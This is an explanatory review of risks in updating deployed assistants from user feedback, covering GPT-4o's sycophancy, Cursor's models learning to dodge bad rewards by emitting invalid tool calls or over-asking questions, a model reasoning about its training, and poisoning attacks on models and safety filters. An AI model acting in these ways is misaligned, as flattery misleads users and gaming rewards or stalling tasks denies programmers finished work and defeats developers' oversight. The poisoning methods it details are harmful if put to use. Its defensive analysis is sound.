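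Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 0.5 higher on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.9 and the ratings 0.1, the frank answer scores 0.22 higher overall. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores 0.02 higher, even though neither signal's scores have changed. OpenAI did not publish its actual weights.

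The combined model's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they talked about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy, which none of the release tests measured. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered misuse by malicious users, rather than the risk of a model telling well-meaning users what they want to hear. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and decided to release the update.

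OpenAI began rolling out the new model on Thursday, April 24, 2025 and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday, April 28, it began returning ChatGPT to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

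The A/B test was a weak check on this update because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. At Meta, the average score from a reward model that predicted heart reactions had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from live users, across ten earlier versions of its chatbot. A model trained to win users' approval will therefore probably do well in a test that measures approval, even if its answers haven't improved.

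In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help if people get tired of flattery, but some may come back for more. Meta picked hearts because they correlated with continued use, but hearts still rewarded a bubbly tone and penalised correct refusals. OpenAI's other changes seem more likely to catch the problem. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and decided that bad behaviour could block a launch even when the A/B results were good.

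Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found a broad effect in tests of 14 models, where placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The models' weights had not changed, so a tester using a blank account could approve a model that behaves worse for people with a long history.

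### Live training at Cursor

Cursor's users rate its models mostly by what they do with the code the models write. The company first used these ratings to train Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the reward in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, using a simplified example in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and making no suggestion earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 25 percent. Training on this reward teaches the model to withhold suggestions that users are unlikely to accept.

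The new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28 percent higher. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and had fewer bad ones to dismiss. A count of accepted suggestions would not have shown this improvement.

Composer has a harder job because it edits files and runs commands to complete whole tasks. Each update uses billions of tokens from users' sessions and changes all the weights. Cursor releases a new checkpoint as often as every five hours, partly so that the training data comes from a recent version of the model. Data from an older version would make training more likely to push a habit past the point where it helps. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits stayed in users' code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Jackson and colleagues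 give no margins of error for these small gains.

Training also taught Composer two ways to avoid bad rewards. One was to deliberately produce invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Composer has to issue a correctly formatted tool call to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally threw away examples with invalid calls, so those calls could never earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting them as negative examples.

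Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking too much, and the share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. The incentive is much like the one in Tab, where making no suggestion earns zero reward, but a programmer who has asked for a finished task gets little from a model that keeps delaying it.

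Reinforcement can produce such habits even if a model never reasons about its training, but some models do reason about it. Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, reported in October 2026 that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considers, unprompted, how its actions might shape later versions of itself. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) say the model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. They warn that the same reasoning could help a model preserve bad goals by behaving well only while being trained.

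### Whether users expose a bad update

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will notice when the model fails. Each instance of cheating then shows developers a problem to fix. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition.

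Their own examples only partly support this. Cursor discovered the excess clarifying questions by monitoring how often Composer made edits, and it doesn't attribute the discovery to user complaints. The definition also doesn't help in practice, because the hard part is knowing whether the reward captures what users want. The reward failed to do so in both of Cursor's cases and in the GPT-4o update, where users in the A/B test liked the worse model.

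Feedback from real users was among the signals OpenAI was watching that weekend, and it helped expose the problem with GPT-4o within days. But by then the update had reached everyone, and the people in the earlier test had given no such warning. Users may be good at noticing an obvious, widespread change even when their average rating of single answers goes up. That would be a reason to read complaints as well as count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and to limit an update to a small group for more than a few days at first.

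The kind of product also matters. A programmer can run the code and will reject it if it fails, however charming the assistant is. Someone who asks whether to quit a job or stop taking a drug may rate the advice months before learning whether it was good. Cursor's results are therefore encouraging for coding tools, but they are weak evidence that live training would be safe for a health assistant. Even in coding, users can miss a security flaw in code that runs without errors.

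This is hard to settle from companies' reports about themselves. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from users' ratings. Cursor could describe only the tricks it had found. Neither company gave refusal rates from before and after, so Meta's lower safety scores are the only sign from these three products that training on users' reactions weakened safety. Companies also choose which failures to make public, though GPT-4o's was too conspicuous to hide. The number of published cases is therefore a poor guide to how often such updates go wrong, even leaving aside any that dishonest raters have manipulated.

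Users' feedback is least likely to reveal a harmful update when it harms other people or only a few users. If the health assistant encouraged only the most dependent 2 percent of its users to stop their treatment, the other 98 percent would have nothing to report, and many of the 2 percent would be pleased with the advice. A user who asks how to poison a relative and gets a useful answer has no reason to complain either.

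## Experiments in which malicious users steer an update

Most of the users described so far, real or simulated, rated answers by how much they liked them. An attacker rates answers to change what the model tells other people. For example, a company that sells supplements might want the health assistant to recommend its pills for high blood pressure. How much the company can achieve depends largely on its access to the training data. A contractor who writes example conversations controls every word, while someone who labels pairs of answers controls only which answer counts as better. An ordinary user can only send messages and rate the replies.

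### Writing or relabelling the training data

Many early experiments let the attacker write training examples, and some recent ones still do. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) describes contributors who collude to write both sides of counselling conversations, so that a model trained on those conversations recommends a particular antidepressant after a cue. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B reliably learned this even when less than 0.6 percent of the dialogue rounds were poisoned, and remained about as useful in other conversations.

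Attackers can also write poisoned preference pairs, in which the preferred answer shows the behaviour they want. In 2023 Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr used such pairs to plant a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests containing a secret phrase. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) note in *Homeopathic Learning* that this attack failed when less than about 5 percent of the preference data was poisoned. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the pairs without a reward model, was easier to poison. Pathmanathan and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in DPO-trained models by poisoning 0.5 percent of the data.

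A model can learn a poisoned preference without fully acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) adapts the training method of PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark for poisoned preferences. After DPO training on data in which 10 percent of the pairs were poisoned, two models preferred the attacker's answer in nearly all of the poisoned pairs but only partly adopted the behaviour when they answered new prompts. One possible reason is that DPO rewards making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. If the preferred answer falls from a probability of 2 percent to 1 percent while the rejected one falls from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, the model now prefers the first answer ten to one but gives it half as often as before.

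An attacker who can't write answers may still be able to swap the labels on existing pairs. RLHFPoison, a 2023 attack by Wang and colleagues, selected swaps that trained the model to write longer answers, which take more computation to generate. Later theoretical work shows why an attacker can plan such swaps in advance. For one pair, DPO's loss is −log σ(βh), where σ is the logistic function, β is a constant and h measures how far training has raised the preferred answer's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. Swapping the labels reverses the sign of h, and subtracting the original gradient from the swapped one leaves β times the gradient of h. In a simplified model, where the gradient of h doesn't depend on the weights, each swap therefore shifts the loss gradient by a fixed amount. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) uses this property to choose swaps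 whose shifts add up to the one the attacker wants, and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO that resist label swaps.

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the minimum number of label flips an attack needs. The results suggest that models with fewer internal features may take fewer flips to attack, but they assume the attacker knows the exact structure of the reward function. Few outsiders would know that about a commercial assistant, and ordinary users can't flip labels on other people's data.

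### An attacker who can only chat and rate

In *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025), the attacker has the same access as any user of a chat product. The attacker can write prompts and give each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but can't write the replies, edit the training data or change the weights. The developer later trains the model on the attacker's ratings together with those of honest users.

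This seems to leave little room for an attack, because a user can't reward an answer the model never gives. Hilel and colleagues got around this by asking the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one. They gave a thumbs-up when it chose the false statement and, in some experiments, a thumbs-down when it chose the true one. After the update, they asked about the same subject without mentioning the random choice.

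They trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), the method that Williams and colleagues used on their simulated users. Its loss is the average over all rated answers of

1 − σ(fβ[r − z₀])

where f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. The term r is the logarithm of the answer's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the original model. The term z₀ is the overall KL divergence between the two models. Training lowers the loss by making liked answers more likely, and disliked ones less likely, relative to the original. The constant β, set to 0.1 here, controls how quickly this effect levels off.

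The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters. A typical training set had 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 came from the attacker. The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset that stood in for honest users.

Hilel and colleagues tested three attacker goals. The first was to make the model treat an invented African jungle animal called a wag as real. The second was to spread false financial news, such as a 9 percent fall in the S&P 500 in one day. The third was to make the model write insecure code that skips the check that a program is connected to the real server, which would let an eavesdropper intercept the program's data. The two-choice tests measured how often the model gave the attacker's statement a higher probability than an acceptable one. In the open-ended tests, GPT-4o judged whether the model's own written answers showed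 the attacker's influence.

| Attacker's goal | Two-choice test, before and after | Open-ended answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 5% → 51%, or 65% with a stronger version | No clear effect at the usual amounts |
| False financial news | 34% → 81% | No clear effect at the usual amounts |
| Insecure code | 0–3% → 53% | 60% insecure |

The stronger version of the first attack added the ordinary question to the end of the attacker's request. For comparison, an attacker who could write the training answers directly raised the rate for the invented animal to 97 percent. Scores on TinyMMLU, a short general-knowledge exam, barely changed in these experiments, so a developer who checked only general ability would have seen nothing wrong. After the attack with direct access, for example, the score fell from 63.2 percent to 62.9 percent.

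The open-ended results are much less alarming for facts than for code. With training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, up to 40 percent of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about the invented animal and the news. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, 16 percent of its answers showed the attacker's influence, but one attacker is unlikely to supply half of a developer's ratings. With just 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, the insecure code appeared in 60 percent of solutions.

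Hilel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to shift a model towards something it already sometimes does than to make it contradict what it knows. Insecure code of this kind is common in public examples, so the model had probably seen plenty of it. If an assistant already answers some harmful requests, an attacker could strengthen that behaviour in the same way, but none of the three experiments tested refusals.

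The two-choice tests can exaggerate how often users would see a false statement. Suppose the model gives a particular true sentence about wags 2 percent of the time, and training raises the false sentence from 0.01 percent to 3 percent. The test now records a success for the attacker because the false sentence is the more likely of the two, but users see it in only 3 percent of answers. A score of 51 percent means that the model chose the false statement about as often as it would by chance, though much more often than before.

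The training method also matters. Hilel and colleagues repeated the attack with DPO and reported an effect of 11 percent on the two-choice test, relative to the untrained model, and false claims in 5 percent of open-ended answers. They call these results comparable to those with KTO, but the figures in the main experiments were far higher, at 51 and 65 percent. The DPO results show that the attack can work with another method, but not that it works as well.

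Different versions of the paper also give different amounts of poisoned data for two of the results, which makes it unclear how much an attacker would need, though not whether the attack works. In the latest version, the success rate for false news stayed at 73 percent with one poisoned example for every 100 ordinary ones. An earlier version gives the same figure for 1,000 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, or one for every ten. For insecure code, the earlier version bases the 53 percent figure on 5,000 examples with 40 percent poisoned, while the latest describes 2,000 examples with 10 percent poisoned.

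### Why so few ratings can matter

Ratings change a model most when it is about equally likely to give either of two answers. Suppose the health assistant can give only a good or a bad answer to a request, and gives the bad one with probability p. We can write p = 1/(1 + e^−s), where a higher s makes the bad answer more likely. In simple reinforcement learning, each rating changes s by the rating multiplied by the slope of the chosen answer's log-probability with respect to s, which is 1 − p for the bad answer and −p for the good one.

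The attacker gives the bad answer a rating of +1 and the good one a rating of −1. The average push towards the bad answer is therefore

p × (+1) × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × (−1) × (−p) = 2p(1 − p)

When p = 0.5, the push is 0.5. When p = 0.01, it is about 0.02, or 25 times weaker, because the attacker mostly sees the good answer, and a thumbs-down on that answer barely changes the model. At the start of training, KTO gives the same push multiplied by β/4.

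Asking the model to choose at random brings p close to one half, whichever answer it would otherwise give. In Hilel and colleagues' tests, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the attacker's answer 47 percent of the time and Zephyr gave it 68 percent. Even at 68 percent, the push is 0.44.

The update directly changes the model's response to the attacker's unusual request, but other users will word their questions differently. The attack works only if the change carries over to those questions, which is possible because the same weights produce both answers. Adding the ordinary question to the attacker's request makes the two prompts more alike, which may be why it raised the success rate from 51 to 65 percent.

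Thousands of honest ratings don't outweigh a few hundred dishonest ones about wags because the honest ratings are about other things. An honest rating of a recipe, for example, changes the weights in a direction that has little to do with wags, so it neither helps nor hinders the attacker.

Adding honest data also doesn't necessarily reduce the total contribution of the dishonest ratings. Hilel and colleagues trained in batches of 33 examples. If 200 of 2,000 examples are poisoned, each batch has about 3.3 of them, and one pass through the data takes 61 batches. If 200 of 20,000 are poisoned, each batch has only 0.33, but one pass takes 606 batches. Either way, the model is trained on all 200 poisoned examples. If the developer stopped after a fixed number of batches, the larger dataset would protect the model because training wouldn't reach most of the poisoned examples.

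Honest ratings weakened the attack somewhat in the financial news experiments. With 2,000 honestly rated examples, adding 1,000 poisoned ones raised the success rate from 27 to 85 percent. With 10,000, the same number of poisoned examples raised it from 32 to 73 percent. But Zephyr had already been trained on UltraFeedback, so it had little new to learn from the honest ratings. Fresh ratings from real users would change the weights more, and might interfere with the attack either more or less than these did, depending on their subject.

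Honest users could counteract the dishonest ratings directly by asking about the same subject, but at first they would rarely see the false answer. If it appears 1 percent of the time, each honest rating has a strength of only 0.02, so cancelling one dishonest rating at p = 0.5 would take about 25 honest ones, assuming the dishonest rating's effect carries over fully to ordinary questions. Honest ratings become stronger as the false answer becomes more common, provided users know that it is false. Far more users would notice a false report of a market crash than a missing security check in code that runs correctly.

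### The number or the share of poisoned examples

Hilel and colleagues found that an attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the data. The largest experiment on this question reached the same conclusion for a different kind of attack. If only the number matters, a popular product with millions of ratings is no safer than a small one, whereas if the share mattered, attackers would have to do more work to steer a larger product.

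In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They inserted documents into the training data that taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but about 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data.

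The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to updating a deployed assistant. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger phrase followed. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly when they trained it through OpenAI's service. In both cases the attackers wrote the training answers themselves, so the result doesn't show how many thumbs-up ratings would have the same effect.

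Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found the opposite for another attack. They asked one model to answer everyday questions briefly while secretly admiring some person, country or religion, then removed every answer that mentioned it. Other models trained on the remaining answers still picked up the admiration. In a test with Gemma 3, mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000, so doubling the number of poisoned examples made no difference when their share stayed at 40 percent.

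One likely reason for the difference is that the clean data contradicted the poison in only one of the studies. Souly and colleagues' clean examples didn't contain the trigger phrase, so they didn't contradict what the model had learned to do after it. Draganov and colleagues' poison was a slight slant spread across ordinary answers, and their clean data included answers to similar questions without that slant. If this explanation is right, ratings about cough syrup would do little to correct the supplement company's false claim, but honest ratings about blood pressure might correct it. Neither team tested this explanation across both kinds of attack.

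Adding clean training data can strengthen an attack. Clarke and colleagues told a Qwen3 8B model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael, which produced lists containing no German. A second copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 similar lists to the training data, written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered in German 72 percent of the time when a message mentioned Michael and never when it mentioned other names.

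Their explanation is that the model must work out what the German-speaking tendency goes with. If every training example involves both Michael and number lists, the model mostly links the tendency to number lists, which ordinary users never ask about. Clean number lists for other people rule that out, leaving Michael as the cue. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model, where the share of the tendency that appears in ordinary conversation is

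L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q n꜀))

Here nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to link the tendency to the task and to the name, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples on their own give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind (q = 1) raises L to 0.76, while adding unrelated data (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03.

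The experiments largely follow this pattern. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. The same effect appeared more weakly with a harmful trait. They trained a model on examples of cheating on simple tasks, with an instruction that asked for the cheating. Under that instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to 6.7 percent of test questions, and to 15.7 percent when they replaced four fifths of the examples with clean ones. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could therefore conclude that it is harmless.

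An attacker's advantage from needing only a fixed number of poisoned examples has limits. Clarke and colleagues found that the effect weakened when clean data diluted the poisoned examples to fewer than one per batch on average. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on clean data slowly weakened one of their backdoors. Frequent updates may therefore remove some planted behaviours, but they also give the attacker many chances to restore them.

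### When only the majority's choice reaches the weights

An update can use ratings in a way that gives a small group much less influence. Labiad, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning without Peeking*, propose making small changes to a model without using gradients from users' conversations. The method compares each changed model with the current best one and keeps the winner. In the variant relevant to users, people vote on which of the two models they prefer. The algorithm receives only the winner of the vote and uses that to choose the next change to try.

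They prove a bound on what dishonest voters can do. Suppose each comparison has s independent votes and the attacker controls m of them. The attacker can change the result only if the honest result is within m votes of a tie. There are 2m + 1 such vote counts, and each is unlikely when s is large. After b comparisons, the chance that the attacker changes the final model is at most

b(2m + 1) / √(2πs)

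The published constant is too small by a factor of two, because the chance that a large number s of fair votes split evenly is about 2/√(2πs). With this correction, 100 dishonest votes among a million have at most a 16 percent chance of changing one comparison. The bound weakens over many rounds. With 150 comparisons, even one dishonest vote per round gives a bound of 36 percent, and 100 make the bound useless. These figures assume the worst case, in which honest voters split almost evenly on every comparison.

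The way the bound grows is more informative than these numbers. If four times as many people vote, the attacker needs about twice as many votes to have the same chance of success. In Hilel and colleagues' experiments, five times as much honest data weakened the attack only moderately. The two results can both be right because they assume very different kinds of feedback:

| | LLM Hypnosis | Tuning without Peeking |
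|---|---|---|
| What users judge | Single answers | Whole models |
| What the attacker controls | The request and the rating | Some of the votes |
| What changes the weights | Gradients from the rated text | Which of two versions won |
| What honest users rate | Mostly other subjects | The same two versions |
| Evidence | Attacks on trained models | A proof |

The most important difference is that Labiad and colleagues' attacker can't give the training algorithm a false statement. The algorithm proposes the changes, and the attacker can only help one of them get chosen. The supplement company would have to wait for the algorithm to propose a version that happened to favour its pills, then swing a close vote.

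This protection also limits how much the model improves, because each vote carries little information. In tests that used scores on school mathematics problems instead of human votes, 300 comparisons raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 77.3 to 78.6 percent and a smaller Qwen model's from 80.0 to 83.6 percent. Labiad and colleagues present the method as an addition to ordinary training, which fits these modest gains.

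The proof also assumes that votes are independent. One person with 10,000 accounts counts as 10,000 dishonest voters, so a developer would still need to detect fake accounts. The bound also does not help when honest users prefer the worse model, as many seem to have done in the A/B test of the GPT-4o update. Labiad and colleagues did not try to poison the method in their experiments, so the proof is the only evidence that it resists poisoning.

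### Retraining a safety filter on attacks

Attackers may also be able to influence an update without rating anything. Many developers place a separate safety filter around their assistant to block requests that look dangerous. Attackers look for prompts that get past these defences, called jailbreaks, and developers retrain the filter on the ones they catch. In a framework called Rapid Response, another language model first writes variations of each new jailbreak, so that the filter learns to recognise the method from a few cases. Anthropic has adopted this framework in its safeguards.

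The attackers therefore write part of the filter's training data. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in jailbreaks. The instructions took effect only when the second model was asked for variations, and they made it produce text of the attacker's choice, which entered the training data labeled "unsafe". Just 18 planted jailbreaks supplied about 1 percent of the 6,000 examples used to train Llama Guard 4, an open filter from Meta.

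One aim was to make the filter block harmless requests. After an attack on questions about professional law, it blocked 98 percent of harmless questions on that subject. When the researchers attacked five subjects in turn, the filter blocked an average of 78 percent of harmless questions on the attacked subject and 5 percent of those on other subjects. An attack on multiple-choice questions made it block all of them. A competitor could use such an attack to stop the health assistant from discussing a particular drug, and a general test of over-refusal might miss the change.

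The second aim was to get dangerous requests past the filter, which was harder because the attacker could add only examples labelled unsafe. Huang and colleagues planted harmless texts, labelled unsafe, from which they had removed all mention of a chosen topic. The filter learned to associate that topic with safety. When they later added the topic to harmful requests, the filter missed up to 96 percent of them.

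Huang and colleagues also tested two defences against the planted prompts and the false alarms they cause. The first, a language model that screened incoming jailbreaks, missed 10 percent of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the clean ones, so an attacker could get 18 through by submitting about 175. The second, a model trained to ignore hidden instructions when writing the variations, cut false alarms on law questions from 98 percent to zero. They had not adapted their attack to this defence, though, and they expect stronger attacks to get past it. Putting the topic-removal examples straight into the training data also created the backdoor, so protecting the model that writes the variations would not stop an attacker who could add training data another way.

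Assistants that update some of their weights during a conversation pose a further risk. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) considers a service that trains on a user's message when its surprise score exceeds a threshold. The service scales the message's influence on training by λe^(s−τ), where s is the surprise score, τ is the threshold and λ is a constant. Each additional unit of surprise multiplies that influence by about 2.7, so the most surprising messages have the most effect. An attacker sends a series of messages to prepare the model for a harmful request at the end, without rating anything.

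### Tay and the evidence from deployed products

The best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) reports that Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours because interactions with trolls had led it to post offensive messages. Tay is weak evidence about training, although people often cite it as a warning about learning from users. Users obtained some of the worst posts by telling Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Public accounts don't show how much of the rest came from stored phrases, the conversation at hand or changes to the model.

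Tay shows that many people will put effort into corrupting a public chatbot, even without a financial motive, and the experiments show that ratings can change a model in ways that an attacker chooses. But neither documents a case in which malicious ratings changed a large deployed model. Hilel and colleagues, Souly and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues all poisoned models or filters that they had trained themselves. The GPT-4o update is not such a case either, because OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to ordinary feedback and the company's own choice of rewards.

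The experiments make the attack easier than it would be in a real product. Hilel and colleagues sent every rating straight into training, whereas a developer can remove suspicious conversations, limit how much each account contributes, or use ratings only to train a reward model. A request that dictates two possible answers and asks for one at random should also be fairly easy to filter out. But an attacker wouldn't need such a request for a question the assistant already answers inconsistently, because p would already be close to one half, and the attacker's conversations would then look much like any other user's.

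Filtering the text is also less reliable when nothing in the poisoned examples looks suspicious. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 ways of cleaning their data. In one, they told a language model exactly how the attack worked and had it remove suspicious examples, and in another they had a model reword every answer. None consistently stopped the transfer. Their attacker controlled the training answers, so a user with only a thumbs-up button may be unable to carry out the same attack. Still, the result suggests that developers should examine the trained model and be ready to undo an update, rather than rely only on the data looking clean.

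It is hard to know how the results for small models apply to the largest ones. A stronger model may assign a higher probability to saying that an invented animal doesn't exist, which would make its ordinary answers harder to change. But it may also generalise more readily from a few examples. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work by Dillon Bowen and colleagues that found larger models more susceptible to poisoned fine-tuning data. Only developers can settle the question, by inserting ratings they know to be dishonest into a copy of their real feedback and training a current model on it.

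Even a successful attack might never be discovered. Outsiders can't see a company's ratings, and attackers have little reason to reveal what they did. If a coding assistant started leaving out one security check, its developer could easily mistake the change for an ordinary bug.

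## Tests of training methods that preserve refusals

Training on a few example refusals can repair an assistant after an update has weakened it, but customers may already be using the weakened version by then. Developers can instead try to preserve refusals during the update by changing the training data, the loss or the resulting weights.

### Two effects of replay

A developer who replays a request for poison can train the assistant to give a stored refusal, or train it to respond as the original model did. The two have very different results, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026). They trained LoRA adapters for two chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on three tasks in a row: completing code, summarizing German text and answering science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples. The replay runs added the same buffer of 500 examples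 to every task, made up of 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless ones with helpful answers. The loss was

L = CE(f(X), Y) + β CE(f(Xᵣ), Yᵣ) + α MSE(f(Xᵣ), Zᵣ)

CE is the cross-entropy, which is low when the model f gives the supplied answers a high probability. The first term covers the task's questions X and answers Y, and the second covers the buffer's requests Xᵣ and supplied answers Yᵣ. The third term is for distillation, which trains one model to match another's outputs. It is the mean squared difference between the new model's logits on the buffer and the original model's logits, Zᵣ. Logits are the scores a model gives every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. Setting α and β to 0 or 1 switched each effect off or on.

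Suppose the original health assistant starts its answer to a certain request with a refusal 70 percent of the time. The second term keeps falling until the new assistant always refuses. The third term, distillation, reaches zero when the new assistant also refuses 70 percent of the time, so it preserves the original's faults as well as its caution.

The table gives rates after the last task, averaged over three task orders. The over-refusal test used 500 harmless requests that sound harmful, so ordinary users would see wrong refusals less often than the table shows.

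| Training | Mistral: harmful compliance | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: harmful compliance | Llama: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No protection | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

On Mistral, supplied answers left harmful compliance 51.1 points below the original model's but raised over-refusal by 53.4 points. With distillation, harmful compliance was 5.4 points lower than the original's and over-refusal was 5.1 points higher. The distilled Mistral still answered almost half the harmful requests because the original had answered just over half. Its small drop in harmful compliance may come from the buffer, which included only harmful requests that the original had refused. On an easier test of harmless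 requests, supplied answers raised Llama's over-refusal from 5 to 25 percent, while distillation left it at 5 percent.

Without protection, harmful compliance rose in all six possible task orders, to an average of 68.7 percent for Mistral and 33.5 percent for Llama. Llama's rate rose to only 10 percent when science questions were the first task it was trained on, but it averaged 48 percent at the end of the two orders that put science questions last. A developer who tried the science update on a fresh model would have badly underestimated its effect on one that had already been through other updates. With both replay terms, the rate ended below the original model's in every order.

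Scores on the new tasks barely differed between methods. For example, Mistral's code score stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 in all four versions. A customer who checked only those scores would have missed both the lost refusals in the unprotected model and the over-refusal in the protected ones.

Some of the over-refusal probably came from the choice of replay examples. In two Mistral runs with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests in the buffer, over-refusal was 11 to 15 points lower and harmful compliance was 1 to 6 points higher. The wording of the requests may also have contributed, though Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not test this. The buffer's harmful requests were direct and its harmless ones read like jailbreaks, so it contained no direct, alarming-sounding questions that the model was supposed to answer.

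Keeping the original refusal direction is not a reliable sign of safety, so measuring it would have been a poor way to choose between these methods. In Mistral, the refusal direction's cosine similarity to the original was 0.98 after distillation and 0.72 after training on supplied answers, yet the model trained on supplied answers complied with far fewer harmful requests. Unprotected training rotated the direction about as far (0.74) and made the model less safe. In Llama, removing each trained model's own refusal direction eliminated 71 percent of refusals after distillation but only 6 percent after training on supplied answers. The refusals that survived in the latter model must have depended on something else, possibly a direction in another layer, since the researchers examined only one layer.

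The contrast between training on supplied answers and distillation held up across three random seeds for one task order. It also appeared in a single run of each method on Gemma-2-9B, although that model gave so few harmful answers to begin with that the differences were small.

### Benign and poisoned data

Distillation works much better when the original model is safer. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) safety-trained the pretrained Llama-2-7B on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests, then fine-tuned it on mathematics problems, film reviews or code. Distillation on 250 replayed safety examples kept compliance with harmful requests at 0.5 percent after the mathematics training, compared with 66 percent without protection. The same kind of distillation had left Mistral at 47 percent. The most likely reason for the difference is that the original Llama model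 had just learned thousands of refusals from the dataset that also supplied the replay examples.

They compared this method with several others from continual learning. One, A-GEM, stores safety examples but uses them only to correct the direction of each training step. If the task gradient is (1, −2) and the safety gradient is (0, 1), their dot product is negative, so a step based on the task gradient alone would raise the safety loss. A-GEM removes the conflicting part and leaves (1, 0), which keeps the safety loss unchanged to a first approximation. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) needs no safety examples. It penalizes changes in the model's final internal states on the customer's own data.

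MagMax merges weights after training. For each weight, it compares the total change from the pretrained model after safety training with the total change after training on the customer's task, and keeps the larger change. If safety training raised a weight by 0.03 and the mathematics training then reduced that increase to 0.01, MagMax restores the 0.03 increase.

| Method | Harmful compliance, benign data | Harmful compliance, 10% harmful examples | Mathematics problems solved, benign data |
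|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 66.0% | 76.7% | 24.8% |
| Distillation with replay | 0.5% | 2.3% | 22.0% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 16.6% | 22.6% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.7% | 20.4% |
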